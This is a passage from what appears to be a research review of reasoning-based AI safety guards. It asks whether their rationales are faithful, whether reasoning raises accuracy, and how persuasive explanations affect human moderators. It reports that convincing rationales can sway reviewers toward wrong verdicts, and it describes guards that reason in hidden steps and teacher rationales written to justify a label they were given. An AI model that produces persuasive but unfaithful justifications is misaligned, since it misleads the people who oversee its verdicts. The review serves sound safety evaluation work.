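Bhambri and colleagues had raters judge statements about how well they could predict and follow the reasoning, whether it had gaps, and whether it fit the facts. The study groups the last two under "faithfulness", but in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms all of these ratings concern plausibility. None of the statements was about whether the reasoning had persuaded the rater that the answer was right.

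Another common method is to compare the model's reasons with those that people give. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) had four models classify texts and then pick out the words that supported the label. When the models judged whether movie reviews were positive or negative, the words they picked mostly agreed moderately with people's choices, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.4 to 0.6. Mistral's agreement with people was only 0.32 in Danish and 0.31 in Italian, yet it classified the reviews almost perfectly, with macro-F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.97. Different people marked the words in each language, which may account for some of the drop. Even so, a classifier can be accurate while picking out words that people wouldn't choose.

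Brandl and Eberle requested reasons only when the model had classified the text correctly, both for sentiment and for detecting signs of forced labor in news articles. That makes sense for studying explanations of correct answers, but it excludes misclassifications, where a convincing rationale from a safety classifier does the most harm.

The reasons people give also aren't always enough for a classifier. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, gave models only the words that people had marked as the reason for a label. In five of six datasets, these words preserved the verdicts of RoBERTa, the most accurate model tested, less well than they preserved those of much simpler models. In one comment from a dataset on personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, the annotator marked one insult but missed another. Deleting the marked insult barely changed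 the model's confidence because the other was still there.

*Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit by Chance and Chang, shows how rationales can come to sound more like the policy without the verdicts getting better. Chance and Chang asked language models to judge 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed, using them among themselves with pride or affection. The average similarity between rationales was above 0.9 for every pair of models, even though the models' verdicts often differed. Such scores tend to be high for any texts on the same subject, so this is weak evidence on its own.

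Chance and Chang got a more telling result when they added definitions to the prompt. The models' rationales for both verdicts used the definitions' vocabulary. "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, even became the most distinctive term in rationales for calling a use of the n-word derogatory. The verdicts improved for some models but got worse for Llama 3 and WildChat. Chance and Chang didn't have anyone rate the rationales, but a reader could easily take the policy's words as a sign that the model had applied the policy.

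### Rationales can sway people toward a wrong answer

Rationales may also change people's minds. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 common-sense questions, such as where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. For each question, GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against each of two answers, one right and one wrong. People read one or both arguments about an answer, then rated its plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Palta and colleagues compared these 3,000 new ratings with earlier ratings from other people who had seen no argument.

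On the 50 questions about social situations, the average ratings were:

| What people read | Right answer | Wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 |
| Argument for the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| Argument against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 |
| Both arguments | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 |

Arguments for wrong answers made those answers seem more plausible, and arguments against right answers lowered the answers' ratings by well over a point. Surprisingly, arguing for a right answer also lowered its rating. Palta and colleagues suggest that people don't expect others to argue for the obvious, so an argument that something is "plausible" can make it seem less than certain. One-sided arguments produced the same pattern on the 50 general-knowledge questions.

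The last column matters most for moderation. Without arguments, people rated right answers 1.77 points above wrong ones. Every kind of argument shrank that difference to about a point or less, and the difference also shrank on the general-knowledge questions. The arguments contained no evidence about the particular case, and ordinary people are experts on these questions. Part of the effect may come from comparing different groups of raters, and arguments on both sides may push people toward the middle of the scale. But the study gives no reason to think that convincing arguments indicate right answers, since GPT-4o could write one for either side.

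Someone who rates a guard's rationales is in a similar position. The rationale supports the guard's verdict and may persuade the rater to accept it. When the verdict is wrong, a high rating for the rationale can mean that it misled the rater. Asking raters for their own verdict before they see the guard's would help detect this.

### What happens to people who moderate

Studies of moderation have mostly measured what people think of explanations, not whether the explanations lead to better decisions. In *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (2025), for instance, evaluators rated models' explanations of why posts had been censored in five countries, using 45 samples for each. They scored preference, fluency and helpfulness, and most preferred Aya-23. The paper concludes that Aya-23 could be a decent helper for a moderator, but the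 ratings don't measure whether a moderator would make fewer mistakes with it.

Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, had GPT-3 explain why tweets were or weren't hateful. People read the explanations, then rated both the explanations and how hateful the tweets were. According to Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, wrong explanations could change people's minds about whether a tweet was hateful. Calabrese and colleagues add that the raters were crowdworkers, who often change their minds about such posts over time even without new information.

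Professional moderators may be harder to sway. Calabrese and colleagues had 25 experienced Snapchat moderators judge 2,400 posts each. Each moderator saw a third of the posts without an explanation, a third with a generic explanation (the policy rule the post supposedly broke), and a third with a structured explanation, which marked the relevant words in the post. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, it would tag "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanizing comparison.

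Generic explanations made no difference to the moderators' speed. Structured ones saved them 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average time, which would add up to almost four hours over 10,000 posts. With structured explanations, 36% of the moderators became significantly faster, 52% didn't change much and 12% became slower. In a survey afterwards, 84% preferred the structured explanations, while most said they looked at the generic ones only when in doubt.

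Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy. Accuracy also didn't drop significantly on the 10% of posts that Calabrese and colleagues had deliberately paired with wrong explanations, or on another 10% that broke no rule. This suggests experienced moderators can use explanations without being misled by them. However, people wrote and checked the explanations, because the best available model for producing them was too unreliable. The study also measured accuracy against crowdworkers' labels, which may have been wrong where the professional moderators disagreed with them.

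In the largest recent experiment, reported in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 ordinary users report illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and choose which provision of German law each post broke. One group worked without help. For the second, an AI assistant highlighted one provision and gave a short rationale. For the third, it listed arguments for and against several provisions without recommending any. The assistant was right about one illegal post in each feed and wrong about the other.

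When the assistant was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the correct provision more often than those who saw a recommendation with a rationale. The recommendation led to faster decisions when the assistant was right. But the reasons people wrote in their own reports were no better with the recommendation than without any help, and were sometimes worse.

### When a rationale helps a reviewer

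A rationale can improve a moderation system even if it leaves the guard's own verdicts unchanged, provided that a person reviews them. Let *a* be the guard's accuracy on the cases under review, *c* the share of its wrong verdicts that the reviewer corrects, and *o* the share of its right verdicts that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The accuracy of the final decisions is then

*a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

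A rationale can raise this figure by increasing *c* or reducing *o*. One that simply persuades the reviewer reduces both. The following numbers are invented, but show how the balance depends on the guard's accuracy:

| What the reviewer sees | *c* | *o* | Final accuracy if *a* = 90% | Final accuracy if *a* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 40% | 3% | 91.3% | 74.2% |
| Rationale that is easy to check | 60% | 2% | 94.2% | 82.8% |
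| Rationale that persuades | 10% | 0% | 91.0% | 64.0% |

A persuasive rationale makes people more likely to follow the guard, which does little harm if the guard is usually right but a lot if it is often wrong. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, recommends that models handle easy cases quickly and give human experts detailed reasons in hard ones, where the context or intent is ambiguous. The guard probably also makes the most mistakes in those hard cases, so a rationale that is easy to check matters more there than one that reads well.

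The "million bucks" rationale could be useful in this way. A reviewer who sees only the label "benign" may pass the item without looking closely. The rationale mentions a printer dispensing $100 bills, so an attentive reviewer might think of counterfeiting and overturn the verdict. But a hurried reviewer might accept the line about financial empowerment. The rationale could therefore raise or lower the accuracy of the final decision, depending on whether the reviewer uses it to check the evidence.

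## Does accuracy rise when reasoning is the only thing added?

In the most careful comparisons, adding reasoning to a guard with a billion or more parameters changed its F1 on the standard test sets by about two points or less, and did not always raise it. The two papers that made reasoning guards popular, both from early 2025, reported much larger gains, but most of those gains seem to have come from something other than reasoning.

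### GuardReasoner and ThinkGuard

Liu and colleagues trained their guard, GuardReasoner, in two stages. First they fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on GPT-4o's rationales for three passes (epochs) through the training data. Then they had the models answer the training items several times and kept the items that got both right and wrong answers. They used a version of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, to make each model prefer a right answer and its reasoning over a wrong one. They gave more weight to items that the models mostly got wrong.

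The largest version averaged 84.09 F1 over the three tasks, against 78.62 for GPT-4o when prompted to reason step by step. Like the lead over Llama Guard 3, this gap doesn't isolate reasoning, since GPT-4o is a general-purpose model. Liu and colleagues came closer to a same-base comparison when they trained the same Llama models on labels alone, from the same four source datasets:

| Model size | Labels only | Rationales and labels | With the DPO stage |
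|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 74.71 | 81.01 | 81.98 |
| 3B | 72.74 | 81.94 | 82.61 |
| 8B | 67.48 | 83.34 | 84.04 |

The DPO stage adds a point at most, while the rationales appear to add 6 to 16. But the label-only scores are strange because they fall as the model gets bigger. An 8B model trained on labels from only one of the four datasets scored 78.89. Adding the other three lowered the score by 11 points, mostly on refusals, where F1 fell from 87.65 to 56.57. Something probably went wrong in training these baselines.

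Na later trained the same 1B model on labels alone, using nearly the same data, and got 81.42, which is 6.7 points above Liu and colleagues' label-only figure and slightly above their figure for rationales without DPO. Differences in scoring can't explain this, because Na's code gives Liu and colleagues' released 1B guard 82.05, close to the 81.75 they reported. The weak baseline therefore accounts for nearly all of the reported gain at 1B. Na didn't train label-only models at 3B or 8B, but Liu and colleagues' baselines look even weaker at those sizes.

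*ThinkGuard* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 for four epochs on up to 15,000 BeaverTails examples. Each example included a critique, which is an explanation of the correct label, written by GPT-4o or a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. On the BeaverTails test set, the fine-tuned model beat the original Llama Guard 3 by 16 points of accuracy and 27 points of macro-F1. Fine-tuning on the labels alone produced most of this gain, raising accuracy by 13.9 points and macro-F1 by 26 points.

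Across four test sets, ThinkGuard averaged 74.8 F1 and the label-only version 72.3. ThinkGuard was 7.5 points better on ToxicChat and 4.9 better on WildGuardMix, but slightly worse on the other two, including BeaverTails. And these gains can't come from reasoning before the verdict, because ThinkGuard gives its verdict first and writes the critique afterwards. Wen and colleagues also tried the opposite order, and reported the results on BeaverTails:

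| What the model learned to write | Accuracy | F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 79.1 | 83.7 | 75.4 |
| Label, then critique | 81.2 | 82.3 | 76.4 |
| Critique, then label | 78.1 | 81.7 | 69.3 |

The model that wrote its critique before its verdict did worse than the label-only model on all three measures. The best results came from the model that wrote its critique after the verdict, although the paper presents "slow thinking" as the way to better guards. These results come from only one test set, and both critique models gained about 11 points of accuracy between 9,000 and 15,000 training examples, so more data might have changed the order.

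### One base model, trained both ways

Na's comparison is the cleanest of these. Na trained each model with and without reasoning for one epoch, and repeated every run with three random seeds. For Llama, Na used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small number of added ones.

Llama-3.2-1B averaged 81.35 F1 with reasoning and 81.42 without. The standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.4 points for every model, so a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.0 to +0.8 points, which excludes a two-point gain.

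T5-base, an older model with 220 million parameters, scored 72.97 with reasoning and 80.02 without. Na attributes this loss to exposure bias. In training, the model always continues from correct text, but at run time it continues from its own text, including any mistakes. A model this small probably writes poor rationales, so the result is weak evidence about the guards that companies would use. Na also concludes that reasoning doesn't help at 3B, but bases this on comparing Liu and colleagues' 3B guard with Na's own 395-million-parameter encoder, which is a different kind of model.

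A team at Nvidia found a small gain. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on WildGuardMix, the dataset that WildGuardTest belongs to, for five epochs. DeepSeek's R1 wrote the rationales after seeing the correct labels. When the team read 100 of them, they found repetition, excessive length and explicit mentions of the correct labels, so they filtered the rationales and regenerated bad ones. The model averaged 84.1 F1 with reasoning and 83.2 without, but the difference varied a lot between test sets:

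| Test set | With reasoning | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation, prompts | 79.3 | 72.4 | +6.9 |
| XSTest, answers | 93.8 | 87.9 | +5.9 |
| WildGuardTest, answers | 78.5 | 77.1 | +1.4 |
| ToxicChat, prompts | 72.5 | 71.7 | +0.8 |
| WildGuardTest, prompts | 88.2 | 88.5 | −0.3 |
| Aegis 2.0, prompts | 83.8 | 84.2 | −0.4 |
| SimpleSafetyTests, prompts | 99.0 | 100.0 | −1.0 |
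| JailbreakBench, answers | 85.0 | 86.1 | −1.1 |
| Aegis 2.0, answers | 77.0 | 81.2 | −4.2 |

Removing the OpenAI set shrinks reasoning's average lead from 0.9 points to 0.1, and removing XSTest as well puts the label-only model ahead by 0.7. Dropping reasoning's two best results biases the comparison against it, but shows that its average lead depends on them. XSTest is also small, with only about 80 harmful answers out of 446, so its 5.9-point gap amounts to roughly ten verdicts.

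The average is itself uncertain. Sreedhar and colleagues ran the trained reasoning model four times on each test item and found a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. That measures how much one trained model's answers vary, not how much the score would change if they trained the model again. In another experiment, they trained reasoning models on four different random samples of 5,000 examples and found a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which gives some idea of how much scores vary with retraining. If the two models in the main comparison vary as much, the standard error of their difference is about 0.7 points, so a gap of 0.9 could easily be chance.

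The result for the second base model, Google's Gemma-3-4B, is harder to dismiss. The model scored 83.0 with reasoning and 80.7 without, a gap of about three standard errors on the same assumption. But part of that gap exists because training on labels alone made Gemma worse at some tasks. Before fine-tuning, it scored 71.3 on OpenAI Moderation and 71.8 on ToxicChat. Training on labels alone lowered these scores to 65.7 and 67.2, while training with reasoning raised them to 75.8 and 72.7.

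### One guard with reasoning switched on and off

In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for three epochs on Liu and colleagues' data. The same fine-tuned model averaged 80.6% accuracy when it wrote reasoning before its verdict and 76.9% when it had to answer at once.

This comparison, which looks like the strongest evidence for reasoning so far, removes reasoning only at run time (A − B in the notation introduced earlier) and not also from training (A − D). The paper describes a single fine-tuning run, on examples that all contained reasoning, so the two modes almost certainly share one set of weights. A model trained only to reason first may do badly when it has to skip that step. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B was more accurate without reasoning, at 80.0% against 77.7%. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy with reasoning by 2.9 points and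 lowered its accuracy without reasoning by 3.1.

The choice of measure matters too. To compute accuracy, Chegini and colleagues flagged an item whenever the model gave "unsafe" a probability above 0.5. They also report the AUC, which doesn't depend on any threshold. On average the AUC was higher without reasoning:

| Test set | Accuracy, reasoning on | Accuracy, reasoning off | AUC, on | AUC, off |
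|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation, prompts | 81.4 | 66.6 | 0.921 | 0.950 |
| WildGuardTest, answers | 75.1 | 65.4 | 0.826 | 0.824 |
| ToxicChat, prompts | 92.6 | 86.7 | 0.945 | 0.972 |
| XSTest, answers | 84.8 | 95.7 | 0.894 | 0.973 |
| HarmBench, answers | 70.9 | 83.4 | 0.710 | 0.879 |
| All nine test sets, weighted by size | 80.6 | 76.9 | 0.855 | 0.884 |

On OpenAI Moderation, reasoning raised accuracy by almost 15 points, yet the model separated harmful from harmless prompts better without it, as measured by AUC. The 0.5 threshold was probably a bad one for the mode without reasoning, and an operator could fix that by choosing another. AUC may somewhat understate how well the model does with reasoning, because reasoning pushes its scores toward 0 or 1 and leaves smaller differences for ranking prompts. Even so, the accuracy gain doesn't show that reasoning made the model better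 at recognizing harm.

Chegini and colleagues also tested eight models with no safety fine-tuning. Reasoning raised accuracy in six, three of them by less than a percentage point, and lowered it in two. Six of the eight had a higher AUC without reasoning. The largest accuracy gain, 11 points, was in the smallest model, Llama-3-1B. Without reasoning, that model got only 54.5% of verdicts right despite an AUC of 0.80, which again suggests a bad threshold.

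Results for OpenAI's models were equally mixed. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a prompt to reason step by step raised GPT-4o's average F1 from 73.72 to 78.62 but GPT-4's only from 79.57 to 79.85. Wen and colleagues found a gain of almost 7 points for GPT-4o on their four test sets. However, GPT-4o declined to process 37% of Liu and colleagues' requests, and they counted each of these as "harmful" or "refusal". A different prompt could therefore change the score just by changing how often the model declines.

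### Why the results differ

These are the comparisons in which researchers trained one base model separately for each format, with reasoning before the verdict in one of them:

| Study | Base model | Epochs | F1 with reasoning | F1 without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 3 | 81.0 | 74.7 | +6.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 83.3 | 67.5 | +15.9 |
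| Na | T5-base, 220M | 1 | 73.0 | 80.0 | −7.1 |
| Na | Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 81.4 | 81.4 | −0.1 |
| Sreedhar and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | 5 | 83.0 | 80.7 | +2.3 |
| Sreedhar and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 84.1 | 83.2 | +0.9 |
| Wen and colleagues, BeaverTails only | Llama Guard 3, 8B | 4 | 81.7 | 83.7 | −2.0 |

Model size alone doesn't explain the pattern. The two studies with trustworthy 8B baselines found effects in opposite directions, and Sreedhar and colleagues' 4B model gained more than their 8B model. Reasoning may still help only above some minimum model size, as the T5 result suggests.

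Na's tie might instead reflect too little training, since one epoch with LoRA could be enough to learn labels but not to learn to write rationales as well. Liu and colleagues' released 1B guard was trained for longer, with three epochs of full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, followed by the DPO stage. In Na's scoring it reached 82.05, only 0.63 points above the label-only model trained for one epoch. So neither the short schedule nor LoRA can explain the lack of a large gain at this size. One epoch was also less of a handicap than it sounds, because Na updated the weights after every 16 examples, or about 8,000 times in all, while Liu and colleagues did so after every 384, or about 1,000 times over three epochs.

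Too many epochs could distort the result in the other direction, because after five passes through the same labels a model may have learned the quirks of one dataset. This could have happened to Gemma. Sreedhar and colleagues trained only on WildGuardMix, which supplied just two of their nine tests. Na's training data came from four collections, which also supplied six of the 13 test sets. If rationales mainly stop a guard from overfitting to one dataset's definition of harm, they should help Sreedhar and colleagues' models more than Na's. ThinkGuard's results also fit this idea, since it lost a little on BeaverTails, its training source, and gained on ToxicChat and WildGuardMix. No study here tested the idea directly, and the 4.2-point loss on Aegis answers counts against it, but it explains more of the results than model size does.

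The quality of the rationales could also matter. Na used rationales from GPT-4o, while Sreedhar and colleagues used filtered ones from R1, a stronger reasoner. None of these studies compared good and bad rationales with everything else fixed, so the data can't rule this out. Sreedhar and colleagues' 8B model scored 84.1 both with full rationales and with rationales cut to a single sentence, which suggests that detail matters little.

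The difference between the two studies' results probably isn't due to how they average their scores. In the Nvidia study, reasoning helped most on OpenAI Moderation, where it added 6.9 points. That benchmark makes up 11% of the Nvidia study's average and about 8% of Na's, so the same gain would have raised Na's average by more than half a point, all else equal.

The remaining problem is errors in the test labels. Liu and colleagues had three annotators relabel items that GuardReasoner had apparently misjudged. With the corrected labels, the 8B guard's average rose from 84.09 to 90.98, a far larger change than any effect of reasoning in Na's Llama comparison or the Nvidia study. But the annotators saw the guard's verdicts and explanations, which may have persuaded them. They also checked only items where the guard disagreed with the label, which favors GuardReasoner. Llama Guard 3 gained only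 about 2.4 points from the same corrections.

Random label errors can't hide a large benefit, however. Suppose a share *e* of the labels is wrong, independently of the guard's mistakes. A guard whose true accuracy is *a* will then appear to have an accuracy of

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*).

The measured difference between two guards is therefore the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a real gain of 5 points is measured as 4. Label errors would do more harm if they were concentrated on subtle prompts, where annotators are most likely to misjudge and reasoning is most likely to help, because a guard's correct answers could then be marked wrong.

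For guards with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the best estimate is that adding reasoning raises F1 by zero to two points on average. The upper end of that range is based on a single training run per format with Gemma. Reasoning does not plausibly explain Liu and colleagues' gains of 6 to 16 points, given Na's results with a better label-only baseline.

### Useless reasoning or easy tests?

Na suggests that the tie may have occurred either because moderation doesn't need written reasoning or because the usual test sets aren't hard enough for it to help. An average score can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

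Suppose 50 of 1,000 test prompts require several dependent steps, like the lock policy with its nested exceptions. A label-only guard gets 30 of these right and a reasoning guard gets 45. Accuracy on these hard prompts rises from 60% to 90%, but overall accuracy rises by only 1.5 points. If reasoning also causes ten extra mistakes on the 950 easy prompts, the overall gain falls to half a point, which most of these studies couldn't distinguish from zero.

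Some of the tests may not be easy. Both versions of Sreedhar and colleagues' 8B model scored 99 or 100 on SimpleSafetyTests, which leaves almost no room for improvement, but only about 72 on ToxicChat. Some of the apparent errors on ToxicChat may be disagreements about what counts as toxic, and reasoning won't fix those if the guard's standard differs from the annotators'.

Na's experiments with the encoder suggest that the average score is not very sensitive to the quality of training. The encoder scored 81.43 with a quarter of the training data and 83.04 with all of it. When Na flipped 30% of the training labels at random, the encoder's score fell by only 2.5 points. Random errors partly cancel out in training, so this doesn't prove that the tests are easy. But if corrupting almost a third of the labels lowers the average so little, the average could easily fail to show a real improvement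 on a small number of difficult prompts.

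## Does the gain come from training on rationales or from writing them at run time?

A guard can benefit from training on rationales (B − D in the earlier notation) or from writing reasoning at run time (A − B). If most of the gain comes from training, a company can train its guard on rationales and have it output only a label, which saves the compute needed to write the reasoning.

On the standard test sets, most of the evidence suggests that the gain comes mainly from training on rationales, not from writing them at run time. But how much each contributes depends on the base model, and no study so far has cleanly separated the two effects.

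### One guard that can answer either way

Sreedhar and colleagues trained guards to work in two modes. In a random half of the WildGuardMix examples, a rationale came before the labels, and the other half had only labels. A marker at the start of each prompt indicated which kind of output to produce. This avoids the main problem with Chegini and colleagues' comparison, in which a model trained only to reason first had to answer without reasoning.

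The table shows average F1 for these dual-mode guards and for guards trained on labels alone. "Custom" refers to tests with policies that weren't in the guard's training data.

| Base model and tests | Labels only | Dual, reasoning off | Dual, reasoning on | Effect of training | Effect of run-time text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard | 83.2 | 84.7 | 84.6 | +1.5 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, custom | 84.5 | 85.5 | 86.8 | +1.0 | +1.3 |
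| Gemma-3-4B, standard | 80.7 | 81.6 | 83.0 | +0.9 | +1.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B, custom | 83.1 | 83.1 | 83.5 | 0.0 | +0.4 |

With Llama, the whole gain on the standard tests appears even when the guard writes no reasoning at run time. On custom policies, writing the reasoning adds slightly more than training on it does. Sreedhar and colleagues therefore suggest turning reasoning on only when the policy is new. Gemma's results don't fit this advice, since writing reasoning at run time helped it more on the standard tests than on custom policies.

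Training on rationales may keep a guard from overfitting to one dataset's definition of harm. With reasoning off, the dual-mode Llama guard beat the label-only guard by 7.2 points on OpenAI Moderation, 4.6 on XSTest answers and 2.7 on ToxicChat. It did slightly worse on both WildGuardTest tasks, which come from the same dataset as its training examples. The guard that always reasons also gained most on OpenAI Moderation and XSTest, so those gains apparently don't require writing rationales at run time.

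The −0.1-point effect of having Llama write reasoning at run time is an average of larger gains and losses. Writing reasoning added 2.3 points on JailbreakBench answers and 1.8 on XSTest answers but subtracted 5.5 on Aegis answers. Without Aegis answers, the average would be a gain of about half a point. The custom-policy gain is also uneven, since writing reasoning added 3.3 points on CoSApien but subtracted 0.7 on the other benchmark.

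This split is uncertain, partly because each figure comes from a single training run. Based on the earlier estimate of how much scores vary with retraining, the difference between two guards has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The training effect of 1.5 points is only about twice that.

The dual-mode guard was also trained on half as many bare labels as the label-only guard. The label-only guard was trained on every example's bare label five times and may have overfit, so it might also have done better with half the data. Sreedhar and colleagues don't report a label-only guard trained that way. They found that a reasoning guard trained on 5,000 examples scored 84.2, as good as one trained on the full set, and concluded that reasoning guards need less data. But without a label-only guard trained on the same 5,000 examples, we can't tell whether that is because of the reasoning.

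Finally, the rationales came from R1, a 671-billion-parameter model much larger than the guard. They contain R1's knowledge of what the harm categories mean, and the guard could benefit from that knowledge without learning to reason.

### One sentence instead of fifteen

The original rationales averaged 15 sentences, or about 300 tokens. Sreedhar and colleagues had R1 shorten them to between one and ten sentences and trained new guards on the results. On the standard tests, both the Llama and Gemma guards did as well with single sentences of about 15 tokens as with full rationales. Gemma scored 83.2 with one sentence and 83.0 with full rationales.

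If these guards benefited from working through a problem in steps, cutting the text by 95% should have made them less accurate. Fifteen tokens leave room for a reason such as "the user wants help picking a lock", but hardly for a ban, an exception and an exception to that exception. But the result doesn't show whether the gain comes from training on rationales or from writing them at run time, because these guards still write one sentence before the verdict. That sentence adds 35% to the time per item, compared with 171% for full reasoning.

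On custom policies, the Llama guard scored 87.8 with full rationales and 85.4 with one sentence. The paper describes a similar drop for Gemma, but its table shows Gemma scoring higher with one sentence (84.0) than with full rationales (83.4).

### Explaining the verdict afterwards

ThinkGuard separates the effect of training on rationales from the effect of writing them at run time, because it writes its critique after its verdict, too late for the critique to influence the verdict. Wen and colleagues put the verdict and critique in separate conversation turns, so an operator who wants only the verdict can stop after the first.

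For a conversation x, a label y and a critique c, training minimizes

−log P(y | x) − log P(c | x, y).

The first term is the ordinary loss for a label-only guard, and only the second includes the critique. Comparing ThinkGuard with the version trained on labels alone therefore measures B − D, the effect of training on rationales. ThinkGuard's average F1 was 2.5 points higher. Its average AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, was also higher, at 79.1 versus 76.8. Because AUPRC covers every threshold, a change in the guard's effective threshold can't explain the whole gain.

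Learning to write a critique after the verdict could improve the verdict because training on critiques adjusts the same weights that produce the verdict. To predict a critique, the model has to represent things like what the user wants, who could be hurt and which rule applies, and it can use the same representation to choose the label. Predicting critiques could also just keep the model from memorizing labels. Training on critiques shuffled between conversations would help distinguish these explanations, because shuffled critiques have the same style and length but the wrong content. Wen and colleagues don't report such a test.

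ThinkGuard got credit for an unsafe item only if it both detected the harm and named the right harm categories. Critiques discuss those categories at length, so part of the gain may come from naming them better rather than detecting harm better.

### Reasoning without words

A guard can also take extra steps before its verdict without writing any text. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, built one, called CoLaGuard. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for three epochs on Liu and colleagues' rationales, leaving out the refusal task. Then they removed the rationales in stages. In the first stage, a hidden step replaced the first reasoning step of each rationale, and the model predicted the rest of the text and the labels. The next stage replaced two reasoning steps, and so on up to six, which covers all the steps in about 80% of the rationales.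 A final stage deleted any remaining rationale text.

When a language model writes a token, it feeds that token's embedding, the vector that represents it, back in as input. In a hidden step, CoLaGuard picks no token. Its next input is based on the mixture

0.6*h* + 0.4*e*,

where *h* is the final internal state at the previous position and *e* is the average embedding of the likeliest next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. A small trained network then converts the mixture into a form the model can use. The second term keeps the input close to what the model normally receives. A version that fed back *h* alone averaged 81.82 F1, about two points below the full method.

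CoLaGuard averaged 83.78 F1 over ten tests, compared with 83.77 for Liu and colleagues' 8B guard, which writes out its reasoning. CoLaGuard took 342 milliseconds per query, while the 8B guard took 4,408. So a guard can match a reasoning guard on these tests without producing any text a person could read.

This still leaves open whether CoLaGuard benefits from its training or from its extra steps. Sai and colleagues tested this by cutting hidden steps from the finished guard:

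| Hidden steps | Average F1 | Milliseconds per query |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.92 | 236 |
| 2 | 82.31 | 256 |
| 4 | 82.43 | 294 |
| 6 | 83.78 | 342 |

They conclude that each step contributes to the verdict. But CoLaGuard's training ended with six steps, so running it with any other number departs from that training, much as answering at once did for Chegini and colleagues' model. Going from two steps to four added only 0.1 points, while going from four to the trained six added 1.35. A guard trained to use no hidden steps might well score higher than 80.92.

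There is no label-only guard trained on the same data to compare CoLaGuard with. Sai and colleagues credit the rationales for CoLaGuard's 5-point lead over Llama Guard 3 even with no hidden steps, but Llama Guard 3 was trained on different data. CoLaGuard also trained for three epochs plus seven one-epoch stages, while the guard that writes its reasoning trained for only three epochs, so the extra training could explain some of CoLaGuard's performance. The results show that readable text isn't necessary at run time, but they don't establish whether CoLaGuard needed to train on rationales.

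### Rationales written for a known answer

Training on rationales seems to matter, and the guards discussed so far mostly learned from rationales by teachers that were given the correct label before explaining it. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a guard for text, images, video and audio, continues this practice. Its teachers received the correct labels for 181,000 examples. A language model then checked the reasoning in three rounds and had faulty rationales revised.

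The method is convenient because it produces a rationale for every example, including ones the teacher would have misjudged. But at run time the guard has to reach a verdict without being given one, and the teacher's rationales may have trained it only to produce justifications for a given verdict.

Wen and colleagues give an example of a teacher doing this. A user asks how to ride the subway without paying, and the chatbot describes two ways. The label is "unsafe", in a category that combines violence, aiding and abetting, and incitement. The teacher, a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, first identifies the problem as theft, then gives a possible reason the label mentions violence: "Maybe because fare evasion can sometimes lead to confrontations." A guard trained on this text learns to connect fare evasion with violence because the teacher had to fit its explanation to a broad category.

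How often this matters depends on how often the teacher disagrees with the labels. Suppose a teacher would give 85% of the examples their official label on its own. Seeing the label may change little for those, but the rationales for the other 15% support a verdict the teacher wouldn't have reached. Such a rationale may teach the guard something the teacher would have missed if the label is right, or give it reasons for a mistake if the label is wrong. Developers could instead keep only rationales in which the teacher reached the official label unaided, but this would remove many of the hardest examples.

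Telling the teacher to hide the label is an obvious fix, and Sreedhar and colleagues included such an instruction in their prompt for R1. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, found that this kind of instruction can backfire. They had a model write reasoning for chat questions with known answers and measured in three ways how much the reasoning depended on the answer. Write X for the question, Y for the answer and R for the reasoning:

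- **Word overlap** is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in R, leaving out words already in X.
- **Dependence while writing** is the average drop in the model's uncertainty about its next token when it can see the answer: H(next token | X, R so far) − H(next token | X, Y, R so far).
- **Recoverability** is how much easier it is to predict Y after reading R.

The table shows their scores on a common scale, where lower means less dependence on the answer.

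| How the model wrote the reasoning | Word overlap | Dependence while writing | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer visible, no special instruction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Told to reason without revealing the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Wrote an abstract outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

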